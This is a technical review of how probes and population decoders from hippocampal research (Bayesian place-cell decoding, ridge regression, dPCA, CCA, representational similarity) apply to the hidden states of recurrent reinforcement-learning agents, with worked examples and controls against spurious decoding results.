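# Decoding goals and task variables from the memory of recurrent reinforcement learning agents with methods from hippocampal research

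## Recurrent memory, hippocampal codes and what it means to hold a goal

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and receives numerical rewards, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent's parameters so that it collects more reward. If the agent cannot observe everything it needs at each moment, designers usually give its network a memory called the hidden state, a vector of unit activities that the network updates at every time step and carries forward. An agent with such a network is called a recurrent agent. The hidden state holds any information the network retains within an episode about the agent's position, task or destination.

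Neuroscientists have a similar problem reading the hippocampus, a brain region that supports memory and navigation in mammals. They record many neurons at once and fit a decoder, a statistical model that predicts some variable, such as a rat's position, from the neurons' joint activity. Machine-learning researchers use the same models on hidden states and call them probes. If a decoder predicts an agent's goal from its hidden state, the hidden state carries information about the goal. Most of the difficulty in this field is in determining whether the agent's choices also depend on that information.

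### How a recurrent agent works

Two equations describe the agent, here in the form that Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, use:

h(t+1) = f(h(t), o(t))

a(t) ~ π(· | o(t), h(t))

The observation at time t is o(t), the hidden state is h(t), and f is the update function. The policy π assigns a probability to each possible action a(t). Training sets the parameters of f and π. After training, these stay fixed, and only h changes as the agent acts.

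Conventions vary a little. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, 2022), the agent first updates its hidden state with the last action and the newest observation, then computes the value of every action from the hidden state alone. Because this hidden state already incorporates the current observation, a decoder can succeed on it by picking up what the agent is observing now.

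The update function comes in several designs. The plain ("vanilla") recurrent network passes a weighted sum of its old state and its input through a nonlinearity. It is hard to train over long delays because the error signals that flow back through time tend to vanish or blow up. Long short-term memory (LSTM) avoids this with memory cells whose contents do not decay. Learned gates control what enters a cell, when its contents reach the rest of the network and when they reset. An LSTM can therefore hold information in a cell while the output gate is shut, and a decoder that reads only the gated outputs would miss that information. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a simpler design with a single state vector.

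In state-space models and other linear recurrent networks, the update is linear in the old state: z(k) = A z(k−1) + φ(b(k)), where b(k) is the recent input and φ is a nonlinear encoder. The matrix A may be fixed or depend on the input, as in the Mamba architecture. Li, Wu and colleagues trained vanilla networks, GRUs and Mamba on mazes and video games, and carried the hidden state over from one episode to the next. In all three designs, once an agent had adapted to its task, its hidden state settled into a closed loop that repeated with the episodes.

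### The T-maze

A T-shaped maze is the usual illustration of why an agent needs memory. *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory* (Bakker, 2001) placed an agent at the start of a corridor, where it saw one of two observations, 011 or 110, indicating whether the reward lay north or south of the junction ahead. The observation was 101 in the rest of the corridor and 010 at the junction, regardless of which one the agent had seen first. The correct turn earned a reward of 4, and the wrong turn a reward of −0.1.

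The input at the junction is the same in every episode, so an agent without memory cannot tell which way to turn and will be right half the time. This is an example of partial observability, in which the current observation does not reveal everything the agent needs to act well. To solve the task, the agent must remember one bit for the length of the corridor. Bakker's LSTM agent learned the task in all ten runs for corridors of up to 50 steps, while a plain recurrent network and a table-based system with a switchable memory bit failed at shorter lengths.

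The task requires only one bit of memory, but trained agents can store much more. Lambrechts and colleagues trained several kinds of recurrent network on a T-maze with a corridor of length 50. They estimated the mutual information between the hidden state and the true situation, meaning the agent's position and the side the treasure was on. The maze has 102 such situations, so the mutual information could be at most log₂(102), or about 6.67 bits. The best agents reached about 6.5 bits, and no network with less than 5 bits achieved the maximal return.

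The networks probably store much more than the one bit needed to choose the turn because of how they were trained. They learned to predict discounted future reward, which depends on the distance to the treasure, so they had to track their position in a corridor where every cell looks the same. A decoder for position would work very well on these agents, but that would not show that their choice of turn depended on position.

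### Goal, rule, plan and next action

A decoder meant to detect an agent's "goal" might be responding to any of four things. The goal itself is the outcome or place that the agent's behaviour is directed at, such as the north arm. The current rule is the relation that makes one arm correct. The planned path is the route, and the next action is the agent's immediate move. In Bakker's corridor, the next action is east whatever the goal. At the junction, the goal and the next action coincide in every episode, so no decoder fitted there could distinguish them.

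A better design makes them differ. Pedamonti, Mohinta and colleagues, in *Hippocampus supports multi-task reinforcement learning under partial observability* (2025), simulated a plus-shaped maze from rat experiments. The agent starts from the north or the south and must choose a side arm. Under the allocentric (world-centered) rule, the reward stays in the same arm, while under the egocentric (body-centered) rule, it is always to the agent's right.

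| Rule | Start | Rewarded arm | Correct turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allocentric | South | East | Right |
| Allocentric | North | East | Left |
| Egocentric | South | East | Right |
| Egocentric | North | West | Right |

The goal arm stays the same across the two allocentric rows while the turn changes, and the reverse is true of the two egocentric rows. When the agent starts from the south, both rules require the same arm and the same turn, so a decoder that separates the rules on those trials cannot be relying on the movement. An agent that always turns right succeeds in three of the four rows without representing any rule or arm, and Pedamonti and colleagues found that agents without recurrence resorted to this habit.

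An agent's behaviour and reward can fit several goals, which is the reason to decode the goal directly from its memory. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes how an agent with a proxy goal can behave much like one with the intended goal during training and differently afterwards. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) rewarded maze agents for reaching objects of a given colour and shape, then offered them pairs of other objects. The agents showed largely consistent preferences that the training objective had not determined.

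### What the agent must remember and what its input supplies

In the plus-maze simulation, the agent normally saw only a small patch around itself, and only the recurrent version learned the allocentric task. When Pedamonti and colleagues showed the agent the whole maze at every step, the version without recurrence also learned every task. The cues were the same, but with the limited view the agent had to remember them when it reached the junction, while the full view supplied them at every step.

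Only the first case tests memory. If an agent receives its goal as part of every observation, decoding the goal from the hidden state shows only that the network passes its input along. The plus-maze simulation has a related problem. The experimenters switched the agent between two output layers, one for each rule, so its choices could follow the right rule even if the hidden state contained no record of which rule was in force.

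*Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction exact for an agent that imitates a given expert. It describes a robot that sees two binary cues, one for the side on which to grasp an object and one for the slot in which to place it, and then waits. The robot's action during the wait depends on neither cue, but it must remember both, which takes 2 bits. After the grasp it needs only the 1 bit for the slot, and after the placement it needs no memory. If the slot cue will reappear before the placement, the robot does not need to remember it during the wait.

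The general definition is recursive and starts from the end of the task. Two histories are compatible if they end in the same observation, require the same action now, and remain compatible after every continuation that could follow both. Memory may merge compatible histories but no others. When compatibility is transitive, it divides histories into classes Γ(t), and the minimum memory is exactly H(Γ(t) | O(t)) bits, the uncertainty about the class that remains once the agent has seen the current observation O(t). This is never less than the memory needed for the current action alone. During the robot's wait, the minimum is 2 bits, while the current action alone requires 0.

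A variable can also be real and observable, and affect the physics, without the agent needing to remember it. In another of their tasks, an early probe identifies one of up to 512 hidden masses. The mass changes how the robot's arm moves but never what the expert does, so the task requires zero bits of memory about it, and the trained memory carried at most 0.04 bit about it during the grasp. The memory held so little partly because training penalized the network for every bit it stored. Ordinary recurrent agents have no such penalty. Lambrechts and colleagues added randomly wandering variables with no bearing on the task to their T-maze, and found that information about them in the hidden state fell during training while information about the relevant variables rose. With four such variables, however, the hidden state still held more information about the irrelevant variables than about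 the relevant ones, so a variable's presence in memory is weak evidence that it is relevant to the task.

Some memory lies outside the network. Li, Xu and colleagues point out that a robot can store a cue in its pose by leaning towards the correct slot, then use that pose to choose the slot. A decoder would find the cue in the hidden state at every step, even if the hidden state had not carried it across the delay.

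### What a good memory has to contain

The classical theory describes a memory that is enough. Given everything the agent has observed and done, Bayes' rule yields a probability for each possible state of the environment, and this distribution is the belief, b. After action a and new observation o′, the belief updates as

b′(s′) ∝ O(o′ | s′) Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s),

where T gives the probability of moving from state s to state s′ and O the probability of the observation. The belief is a sufficient statistic for control: an agent that knows b can discard the rest of its history and still act optimally. Other summaries qualify as well. One example, which *Reinformed Dreamer* (2026) reviews, is any recurrent summary that predicts the next reward and observation for each action.

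Sufficiency does not establish what a successful agent must store. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) gives a partial answer for an agent that must pursue various goals in several versions of an environment, called domains, without being told which domain it is in. Suppose that in two domains every good policy passes through the same state with probability at least ρ. Suppose also that, for some goal, the two domains share no right actions at that state, and every right action is better than every wrong one by at least a margin ε_gap. Then an agent close enough to optimal in both domains must have different distributions of memory states at that point. The policy depends only on the memory and the goal, so identical distributions would give identical action probabilities, which cannot favour the right actions in both domains.

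The total variation distance between the two memory distributions (0 if they are identical, 1 if they never overlap) is at least 1 minus the sum, over the two domains, of ε_opt / (ρ γᵗ ε_gap). Here ε_opt is the value the agent loses relative to the optimum, γ is the discount factor and t is the time of arrival in a given domain. If the agent always reaches the junction (ρ = 1), discounting is negligible (γᵗ ≈ 1), the margin ε_gap is 1 and the agent loses at most 0.1 in each domain, the distance is at least 0.8.

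This result shows only that the memory must keep the differences between domains that change what the agent ought to do, not that the full dynamics of the environment can be decoded from it. To show that, Yamin and colleagues need the stronger premise that the memory is value-sufficient for a family of extra "probe" goals, meaning that a readout from memory can predict, to within a small error, the best achievable value of each action under each of those goals. If the probe goals are rich enough to test one-step predictions, a decoder of the local dynamics exists. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, instead derives a world model from near-optimal performance on a very large family of multi-step goals. That method reconstructs the model by querying the agent's choices, without access to its hidden state, and the theorem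 does not cover an agent that has learned only a single task.

Yamin and colleagues illustrate their result in a T-shaped gridworld. The observation includes the goal, up or down, at every step. In one domain the "up" and "down" actions work normally, and in the other they are swapped. The agent can find out which domain it is in only by trying one of these actions. On the first visit to the junction, a linear decoder of the domain scored 0.48 on the agents' internal activity, which is chance. After an agent had entered an arm and come back, the score was 0.97 to 1.00 for agents with memory and 0.50 for one without. This timing is persuasive because the domain could be decoded only after the agent had a chance to learn it. But the recurrent agents reached the right endpoint in only 75 to 78 per cent of episodes, well short of the near-optimal performance the theorem assumes. The experiment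 therefore shows that these agents held the domain in memory, but does not show that they had to.

This theory does not determine the format of the code, because any reversible transformation of a sufficient hidden state is also sufficient. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. The Bayesian update is nonlinear, so a linear memory cannot in general reproduce it. When the environment's transitions are deterministic, however, a linear memory can exactly track the logarithms of the unnormalised belief, and softmax (exponentiate, then divide by the total) converts these into the belief. The two codes support the same decisions, but a decoder restricted to weighted sums could read the logarithms directly from the memory and still decode the probabilities poorly. A decoder may therefore fail because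 it assumes the wrong format, even when the memory contains the variable.

### Place cells, grid cells and goals in the hippocampus

Researchers who study animals start from how the brain represents position. Place cells, in the hippocampal regions CA1 and CA3, fire mainly when the animal is in one part of its environment. Grid cells, in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, fire at places that form a hexagonal lattice. Researchers dispute whether artificial networks develop the same pattern when they learn to navigate.

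Evidence that the hippocampus also codes goals is more mixed. *Insensitivity of Place Cells to the Value of Spatial Goals* reviews earlier studies, some of which found no response to goals, some extra firing near them, and some that place fields migrated towards them. The result seems to depend on the task, including how new the goal is and how stereotyped the animal's path is.

The honeycomb maze removes several of these confounds. A rat waits on one platform until two neighbouring platforms, chosen pseudo-randomly, rise. It steps onto one of them and repeats this until it reaches an unmarked goal. It cannot plan an exact path because it does not know which platforms will rise, and it often has to move in a direction other than the goal's. In *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation*, Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026) analysed recordings from five rats in this maze.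 They decoded the locations in each theta sweep, a brief sequence in which place cells for successive locations fire within one cycle of a 6–12 Hz brain rhythm.

The sweeps pointed towards the remembered goal, largely independently of where the rat was moving or facing. After the experimenters moved the goal, the sweeps favoured the new location over the old one, which is evidence against a fixed preference for one part of the room. Sweep direction did not predict the rat's later movements or headings, so the sweeps seem to encode the goal rather than the next action. Sweeps were also better aligned with the goal before correct choices than before incorrect ones. This links the code to performance, though it is a correlation across five animals.

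In *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps*, Golipour, Mozaffarilegha and colleagues (2026) had rats run along a straight track between three rewarded wells, and moved the middle well between blocks of trials. CA1 activity differed between blocks along a direction nearly at right angles to the directions that coded position, so a single decoder could read the rat's position equally well in all blocks. Golipour and colleagues call the separate signal a "goal state", meaning the current arrangement of rewarded wells rather than the rat's next destination. In the terms used above, it is closer to the rule in force than to the goal.

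They then used light to silence neurons in the nucleus reuniens, a part of the thalamus that connects the prefrontal cortex with the hippocampus. The accuracy of decoding the goal state from CA1 fell from 72.8 to 65.6 per cent, while position coding survived. The rats' success hardly depended on the clear task signal that the decoder had found in CA1. Their accuracy was 89.5 per cent without silencing and 86.5 per cent with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Silencing only weakened the signal, but earlier lesion studies suggest that rats can perform this task without a hippocampus at all.

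## How population decoding works on neurons and on hidden states

A decoding score, such as the 72.8 per cent accuracy for the goal state in CA1, depends on the neurons, the type of decoder, how the researchers divided their data between fitting and testing, and the score they could have reached without the neurons. The same holds for hidden states. Most of the methods began in neuroscience and statistics, and some of their assumptions suit spiking neurons but fail for the units of an artificial network.

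### Bayesian decoding of position

The standard decoder for place cells starts from firing-rate maps. The map fᵢ(x) is the average rate at which cell i fires when the animal is at place x. The decoder uses these maps and the number of spikes nᵢ that each cell fired in a short window of length τ to compute the probability that the animal is at each place. *Interpreting Neuronal Population Activity by Reconstruction* (Zhang, Ginzburg and colleagues, 1998) sets out this method, which assumes that each cell's spike count follows a Poisson distribution and that the cells fire independently at any given place.

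Under the Poisson assumption, cell i fires nᵢ spikes at x with probability (τfᵢ(x))^nᵢ exp(−τfᵢ(x)) / nᵢ!. Independence allows these probabilities to be multiplied over all the cells. Bayes' rule then brings in the prior P(x), usually the share of time the animal spends at x. Dropping every factor that is the same for all places leaves

P(x | n) ∝ P(x) ∏ᵢ fᵢ(x)^nᵢ exp(−τ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)).

Suppose one cell fires at 10 Hz at place A and 2 Hz at place B, while a second cell fires at 2 Hz at A and 10 Hz at B. In a window of 0.2 s, the first cell fires twice and the second once. Raising each rate to the power of its cell's spike count and multiplying the results gives 10² × 2 = 200 for A and 2² × 10 = 40 for B. The rates add up to 12 Hz in both places, so the exponential factor cancels. With equal priors, the probability of A is 200/240, or 5/6. If the animal spends five times as long at B as at A,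 a prior proportional to that time makes the two places equally likely.

The exponential factor matters when total firing differs between places. It makes a window without spikes count as evidence for places where the recorded cells seldom fire. Suppose that at a third place, C, both cells fire at only 1 Hz. If neither cell fires during the window, the likelihood of C is about 7.4 times that of A (exp(−0.4)/exp(−2.4)).

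Zhang and colleagues tested several decoders on data from two rats running along narrow tracks. They built the rate maps from the first half of each session and decoded the second half in 1 s windows. The mean errors, converted here to centimetres, were roughly as follows.

| Decoder | Rat 1 | Rat 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of place-field centres, weighted by spikes | 31 cm | 20 cm |
| Bayesian, each window on its own | 19 cm | 6 cm |
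| Bayesian, with a continuity constraint | 7 cm | 4 cm |
| Theoretical minimum | 3 cm | 2 cm |

The weighted average did worst partly because it can land in the middle of the maze, where the rat never goes. The continuity constraint removed many erratic jumps by multiplying the probability of each place by a term that favours places near the last decoded one. This term adds knowledge about how rats move, but it doesn't make the spikes within the window more informative. The prior also contains knowledge about behaviour, so a flat prior makes the score easier to interpret if the aim is to measure what a population encodes. *The dorsal and ventral hippocampus contribute differentially to spatial working memory* and *Intrinsic cellular persistent firing sustains hippocampal spatial representations during working memory* both use a flat prior.

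Neither assumption is quite true. Zhang and colleagues found that place cells fired in bursts more often than a Poisson process would, and with a rhythm that such a process lacks. Most pairs of cells were independent, mainly because their place fields did not overlap. The decoder still worked, and these violations may not matter much in practice, since an empirical look-up table gave results similar to those of the Poisson formula in *Mouse Visual Cortex Is Modulated by Distance Traveled and by Theta Oscillations*.

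### What changes with noiseless units

A Poisson model cannot describe the activities of hidden units, because they are real numbers and often negative. They are also noiseless, so an agent that starts from the same hidden state and receives the same inputs will always reach the same hidden state. Activity still varies between visits to one place because the agent arrives by different routes and at different times, and the decoder has to model this variation instead of spiking noise.

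The simplest choice is a Gaussian distribution around the average hidden state μ(x) for each place, with the same covariance Σ everywhere:

P(h | x) ∝ exp(−½ (h − μ(x))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ(x))).

Suppose two units average (0.8, 0.2) at place A and (0.2, 0.8) at place B, and both vary independently across visits with standard deviation σ. If the two places are equally likely, the log odds of A against B are (μ(A) − μ(B))·h / σ², where h is the current hidden state. For h = (0.6, 0.4), the log odds are 0.12/σ². If σ = 0.3, the probability of A is about 0.79. With the same averages but σ = 0.1, the odds are more than 100,000 to 1. The log odds are a weighted sum of the unit activities, which is one reason linear decoders are a natural first choice for hidden states.

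Decoders succeed more easily on agents than on animals, partly because hidden states lack the random noise of neural spiking. A tiny difference in a neuron's firing rate is lost in that noise unless the experimenter averages over many cells or a long time. In a hidden state, a difference of 0.001 between two conditions can be perfectly decodable if nothing else changes that unit's value, even if the difference is far too small to affect what the agent does. Researchers can also record every unit over as many episodes as they want. Successful decoding is therefore less informative in agents than in animals unless researchers use controls.

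### Ridge regression

Ridge regression is the usual tool for continuous variables such as position. It predicts a variable y from the hidden state with a weight matrix W and a constant c, chosen to minimise

Σₜ ‖y(t) − W h(t) − c‖² + λ‖W‖².

The first term is the squared prediction error. The second penalises large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If H and Y hold the centred hidden states and targets, with one column per time step, the solution is W = Y Hᵀ (H Hᵀ + λI)⁻¹. For a categorical variable, such as the goal arm, logistic regression with the same penalty serves the same purpose.

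Population decoding measures only how well a weighted sum of neuron or hidden-unit activities predicts a variable in new data. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) applied it to an LSTM agent that steers a simulated drone past other aircraft. They standardised each target and used the score 1 − RMSE², where RMSE is the root-mean-square error. A perfect decoder scores 1, and always guessing the mean scores 0. The scores were 0.80 to 0.86 for the drone's position, 0.72 for the distance to the nearest aircraft, and 0.91 for the next action. The next action was expected to score highly, because the network computes it from the same hidden state.

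The penalty keeps the decoder from fitting noise in the training data, but it also shrinks the weights most along directions of the hidden-state space with little activity. If the summed squared activity along a direction is s², ridge regression multiplies the ordinary least-squares weight by s²/(s² + λ). With λ = 1, a direction with s² = 100 keeps 99 per cent of its weight, and a direction with s² = 0.01 keeps about 1 per cent. Ridge regression can therefore miss a variable encoded along a direction with little activity. Standardising each unit before fitting changes how much activity lies along each direction, so it can change the result.

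The main assumption of a linear decoder is that a weighted sum of activities can predict the variable. Headings of 359° and 1° are only 2° apart, but a weighted sum that predicts degrees has to jump between them. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) deals with this by predicting the cosine and sine of each angle. It also compares linear decoders to a small neural network with two hidden layers. If the neural network succeeds where the linear decoder fails, the information is present in a format that a weighted sum cannot extract. But the network may itself have computed the variable from other information in the hidden state.

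Even a linear decoder can recover a variable that no unit represents. If a hidden state stores the positions of the agent and its goal in separate units, ridge regression will decode the displacement from agent to goal perfectly, because the displacement is the goal's position minus the agent's, which is a weighted sum. Linear decoders also cannot separate variables that always occur together, such as the goal and the turn at the end of a T-maze. Finally, the network may not rely on the directions that a decoder finds. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) found that deleting the directions identified by linear decoders affected performance about as little as deleting random ones.

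### Demixed principal component analysis

Ridge regression decodes one variable and ignores population activity unrelated to it. Demixed principal component analysis (dPCA) divides the whole activity into parts that depend on different task variables. Kobak, Brendel and colleagues (2016) developed the current version in *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* for brain areas where single neurons respond to several variables at once.

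The first step uses averages to split each unit's activity into parts, as in an analysis of variance. For example, a plus-maze agent may have to reach the east or west arm by turning right or left. One unit has an average activity of 5 for east-right, 3 for east-left, 3 for west-right and 1 for west-left. The east goal and the right turn each add 1 to the unit's overall mean of 3, while the west goal and the left turn each subtract 1. These effects fully account for the four averages, so the goal and the turn do not interact in this unit. Repeating this for every unit and time step splits the data matrix X into a part X_φ for each variable or interaction φ, plus a part for variation between trials of the same kind.

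For each part, dPCA then finds a decoder matrix D_φ, which compresses the full activity into a few components, and an encoder matrix F_φ, which expands them again. Together they minimise

‖X_φ − F_φ D_φ X‖² + μ‖F_φ D_φ‖².

The input is the complete activity X, but the target is only X_φ, the part that depends on φ, so a component that captures the goal but also varies with the turn increases the error. The components can be found without iterative search by regressing X_φ on X with a ridge penalty, applying ordinary principal component analysis to the fitted values, and keeping the first few components.

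Demixed principal component analysis (dPCA) estimates how much of a population's activity depends on each variable, and along which directions. Kobak and colleagues analysed 832 prefrontal neurons from monkeys that compared two vibrations. Two earlier methods that also used task information gave components that explained only 22 and 23 per cent of the variance. Ordinary principal component analysis explained 69 per cent with six components but mixed the stimulus with the decision. dPCA separated the two and explained almost as much variance. In all four datasets, between 65 and 90 per cent of the signal variance depended only on time within the trial. Hidden states may well have a similarly large component that depends only on time, in which case a variable that happens to change over an episode will be easy to decode from it.

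dPCA needs discrete variables, and every combination of their values must occur. The four plus-maze cases tabulated earlier never require the agent to reach the west arm by turning left, so dPCA cannot separate the averages for goal, turn and their interaction. Kobak and colleagues had the same problem with rats that made almost no errors on pure odours, and left those trials out. Agents also choose their own actions, so some combinations will be much more common than others. Averaging within each combination first gives every combination equal weight. Even with complete data, dPCA fails if two variables drive the activity along the same directions. Kobak and colleagues also needed about 100 neurons for satisfactory results.

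Researchers who use dPCA to compare agents with rats have to choose their variables carefully, because an interaction between two variables can be a third variable. If the last average in the plus-maze example were 5 instead of 1, the unit would have no goal effect and no turn effect, only an interaction. An agent that starts from the south reaches east by turning right and west by turning left. Those two combinations would have an activity of 5, so the unit would encode the starting arm. Kobak and colleagues describe a real case in monkeys that judged whether two squares appeared in matching locations. The interaction between the first square's location and the decision was the location of the second square.

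### Canonical correlation and representational similarity

Comparing two populations raises a different problem, because unit 12 of an agent has no counterpart in a rat. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for signals that the populations share. Let X and Y hold their activities at the same n moments or under the same n conditions. CCA finds weights a and b that maximise

corr(aᵀX, bᵀY) = aᵀΣ_XY b / √(aᵀΣ_XX a · bᵀΣ_YY b),

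where Σ_XX and Σ_YY are the covariances within each population and Σ_XY is the covariance between them. It then finds a second pair of weighted sums, uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

CCA assumes that the samples correspond, so that column 40 of X and column 40 of Y come from equivalent moments. It also assumes that the shared signals are linear in both populations. Replacing either population's activity with an invertible linear mixture of it doesn't change the result. This is useful when the units have no natural correspondence, but it means that CCA can't be used to determine whether two populations arrange their information in the same way. A shared signal that accounts for 0.1 per cent of the activity also counts as much as one that accounts for half. A high correlation doesn't show that two systems solve the task in the same way, because they will also correlate if they receive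 the same input or if both ramp up steadily during a trial.

Canonical correlation analysis overfits severely. For two unrelated populations of 50 units each and 200 independent samples of pure noise, the highest canonical correlation is close to 0.87, according to random-matrix theory. With 100 samples it reaches 1. Consecutive time steps are far from independent, so a recording with thousands of steps may behave like one with a few hundred samples. The remedy is to fit the weights on some trials and compute the correlation on others, usually after reducing each population to a few principal components.

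Representational similarity analysis avoids fitting weights altogether. For each pair of conditions i and j it computes how different a population's average activity patterns are, for instance as

dᵢⱼ = 1 − corr(h̄ᵢ, h̄ⱼ),

and then computes the rank correlation between the distances from one population and those from the other. This asks whether two systems treat the same conditions as alike. One can also compare a population with a hypothesis. In the four plus-maze cases, a population that encoded only the goal would give the egocentric north trials a pattern unlike the other three. If it encoded only the turn, the allocentric north trials would be the odd ones out. These predictions are easy to tell apart, but four conditions give only six distances, which is very little to base a conclusion on.

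The analysis assumes that the chosen distance is the relevant one and, in its basic form, gives every unit equal weight. A few very active units can therefore dominate the result, and the analysis may miss a variable that matters to behaviour but accounts for little of the activity. It also cannot separate the effects of a variable from the effects of the input that comes with it. Li, Wu and colleagues compared the closed loops that hidden states form in adapted agents and found that similar behaviours went with loops of similar shape. They conclude that the memory organises behaviours by how they relate to one another. That may be so, but agents that take similar paths also receive similar observations, which could produce similar loops without any such organisation. Computing the same distances from the observations alone would show how much of the similarity between loops the observations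 could explain.

### Decoding the past and the future

All the decoders so far pair activity with the variable at the same moment. Time-shifted decoding fits a separate decoder for each delay k:

y(t + k) ≈ W_k h(t) + c_k.

The target lies in the past when k is negative and in the future when k is positive. Plotting the score against k shows how far into the past or future the present state is informative. Zhang and colleagues similarly shifted the window of spikes in time relative to the rat's position. Their decoder was most accurate when the window was centred within 100 ms of the present.

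In the drone simulation, which runs in 0.1 s steps, Conrad and colleagues decoded the agent's position and the distance to the nearest aircraft from 10 steps earlier with scores of 0.72 to 0.84. For 30 steps earlier, the scores fell to between 0.55 and 0.64. Scores for the future distance to the nearest aircraft were 0.70 at 10 steps ahead and 0.69 at 30 steps ahead, nearly as high as for the present. Conrad and colleagues interpret the scores for the past as evidence of a fading memory and those for the future as evidence of short-range prediction.

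Decoding past or future positions does not by itself show memory or planning. Position changes slowly, so any code for the present position is also a fairly good code for positions a second ago and a second from now. Good scores could therefore come from inferring the past from the present, or from the continuation of current movement, rather than from a stored past or a plan. Telling these apart requires comparing the hidden state with something simpler.

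### Controls that can overturn a result

The most common source of false results is the way the data are split into training and test sets, because hidden states at neighbouring time steps are nearly identical. Suppose an agent runs 20 episodes of 100 steps each, and a researcher then labels each episode "north" or "south" by tossing a coin. Hidden states from the same episode resemble one another, so the data form about 20 clusters, and a linear decoder with 512 weights can fit almost any labelling of 20 clusters. If the researcher randomly assigns individual steps to the training and test sets, nearly every test step has a neighbour with the same label in the training set, and the decoder can score close to 100 per cent on these random labels. If the researcher holds out whole episodes for testing, the decoder scores about 50 per cent.

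When a goal stays fixed within an episode, the effective sample size is the number of episodes. With 20 independent episodes, the standard error of the accuracy at chance is about 11 percentage points. Treating all 2,000 steps as independent would reduce it to 1.1 points, and a chance result could then appear statistically significant.

Conrad and colleagues met this requirement by fitting on episodes from 250 random seeds and testing on 250 others. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) fitted decoders to the first 75 per cent of each foraging episode and tested them on the rest. This separates most neighbouring steps, but the training and test data still come from the same arenas. In rats, a split by time is also complicated by the fact that decoders can become less accurate over time. When Zhang and colleagues fitted a decoder to a single three-minute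 block, its errors tended to grow for blocks further away, both earlier and later.

The penalty λ must also be chosen using only the training data. Trying 20 values and reporting the one that does best on the test set uses the test set for training. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026), which decodes the eventual outcome from the activity of a language-model agent, chooses the penalty with a second split inside each training set. It also keeps all runs of the same task on the same side of each split, so that a decoder cannot score well just by recognising the task.

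Leaving out failed episodes can also inflate a score. *ALER* (2026) decoded three kinds of variable separately at the junctions of a T-maze whose rules could change which turn the cue called for. In the hardest version, the initial cue could be decoded from one of the agent's internal states with an accuracy of 0.98, but the two flags for the rules in force with only 0.70 and 0.64. Accuracy for the required turn was 0.70 over all episodes and 0.87 over successful ones. The memory may have been better in successful episodes, but in those episodes the required turn is also the turn the agent makes. If an agent succeeds 70 per cent of the time and its state contains only its chosen turn, a decoder that reads off that turn will match the required one in 70 per cent of all episodes and 100 per cent of successful ones.

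Shuffled labels show what score to expect by chance. The researcher reassigns the labels at random, refits the decoder, and repeats this many times. If 80 per cent of episodes have a north goal, the shuffled decoders will score about 80 per cent by always predicting "north", so a real score of 81 per cent is barely above chance. The shuffle must move labels between whole episodes, because shuffling single time steps destroys the slow changes in the labels but leaves those in the hidden state. The chance scores are then too low and vary too little, which makes a coincidental match between the labels and the hidden state look significant.

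Different shuffles rule out different explanations, depending on what they scramble. In *Volitional activation of remote place representations with a hippocampal brain–machine interface* (2023), Lai, Tanaka and colleagues let rats move through a virtual arena using a decoder that translated hippocampal activity into positions. They needed two shuffles to rule out two simpler explanations for the rats' success. When they exchanged spike trains between cells, simulated journeys to the goals took much longer, so the rats could not have succeeded just by raising or lowering their overall hippocampal activity. When they kept the real journeys but shuffled the goals, reaching the goals also took longer, which rules out aimless wandering.

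An untrained network is a necessary comparison because recurrence alone provides some memory. In a random network where the trace of an input shrinks by 10 per cent at every step, the trace of the cue after a 50-step T-maze corridor is 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a per cent of its original size. A decoder fitted at the junction can still recover the cue perfectly, because the network has no noise and all the other observations are the same in every episode. Perfect decoding from a trained agent would therefore be no evidence that training had taught it to remember. The fairest version of this control feeds the untrained network the same observations that the trained agent received.

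Trained networks sometimes differ clearly from randomly initialised ones. Li, Wu and colleagues slightly disturbed the joint state of agent and environment and measured whether the disturbances grew. The disturbances shrank in trained agents and grew in randomly initialised ones, so training produced this stability.

A decoder that receives only the current observation measures what the agent could know without memory. In the drone study, the observation includes the drone's distances to the boundaries of a square region 20 m across, which nearly determine its position. The score of 0.80 to 0.86 for current position is therefore no evidence of memory. The scores for past position are hardly better evidence, because the drone flies at most 1.5 m in 10 steps. If its positions were spread evenly over the region, its current position alone would predict its position 10 steps earlier with a score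 of about 0.97, well above what the hidden state achieved.

The agent needed memory for something, since a version without recurrence reached its destination only about 10 per cent of the time even with the lightest traffic. The destination is a better target for a decoder because the agent could observe it for five steps but not for the next 40.

The observation decoder must also be able to learn nonlinear relationships. A recurrent network can transform its current input into features that a linear decoder can use, so a linear decoder may do better on the hidden state than on the raw observation even when memory contributes nothing. Using a small neural network to decode the observation makes the comparison fairer.

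For future position, the comparison is a decoder that receives the agent's current position x(t) and velocity v(t). The simplest one extrapolates:

x̂(t + k) = x(t) + k v(t).

An agent that walks down a corridor at one cell per step will be 10 cells further on in 10 steps. A decoder can therefore predict its future position almost perfectly from a hidden state that contains only its present position, even if the agent has no plan. Simmons-Edler and colleagues used the average displacement as a baseline, which reflects how far their agents typically moved but not where they were heading. A stronger baseline would also learn habits from the training episodes, such as a tendency to turn left after passing a certain lake. The hidden state adds information about the future only if including it improves such a baseline's predictions in held-out episodes.

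Turning points are the best place to test whether a hidden-state decoder improves on a baseline that uses only position and velocity. Five steps before the junction of a T-maze, the agent's position and velocity show that it will go straight on, but not which side it will then choose. If both sides are equally common, the baseline can get the side right only half the time. A hidden-state decoder that does much better is using information about the future route that is not in the agent's current position and velocity. In a T-maze, that information could still be the remembered cue, the goal or the coming turn.

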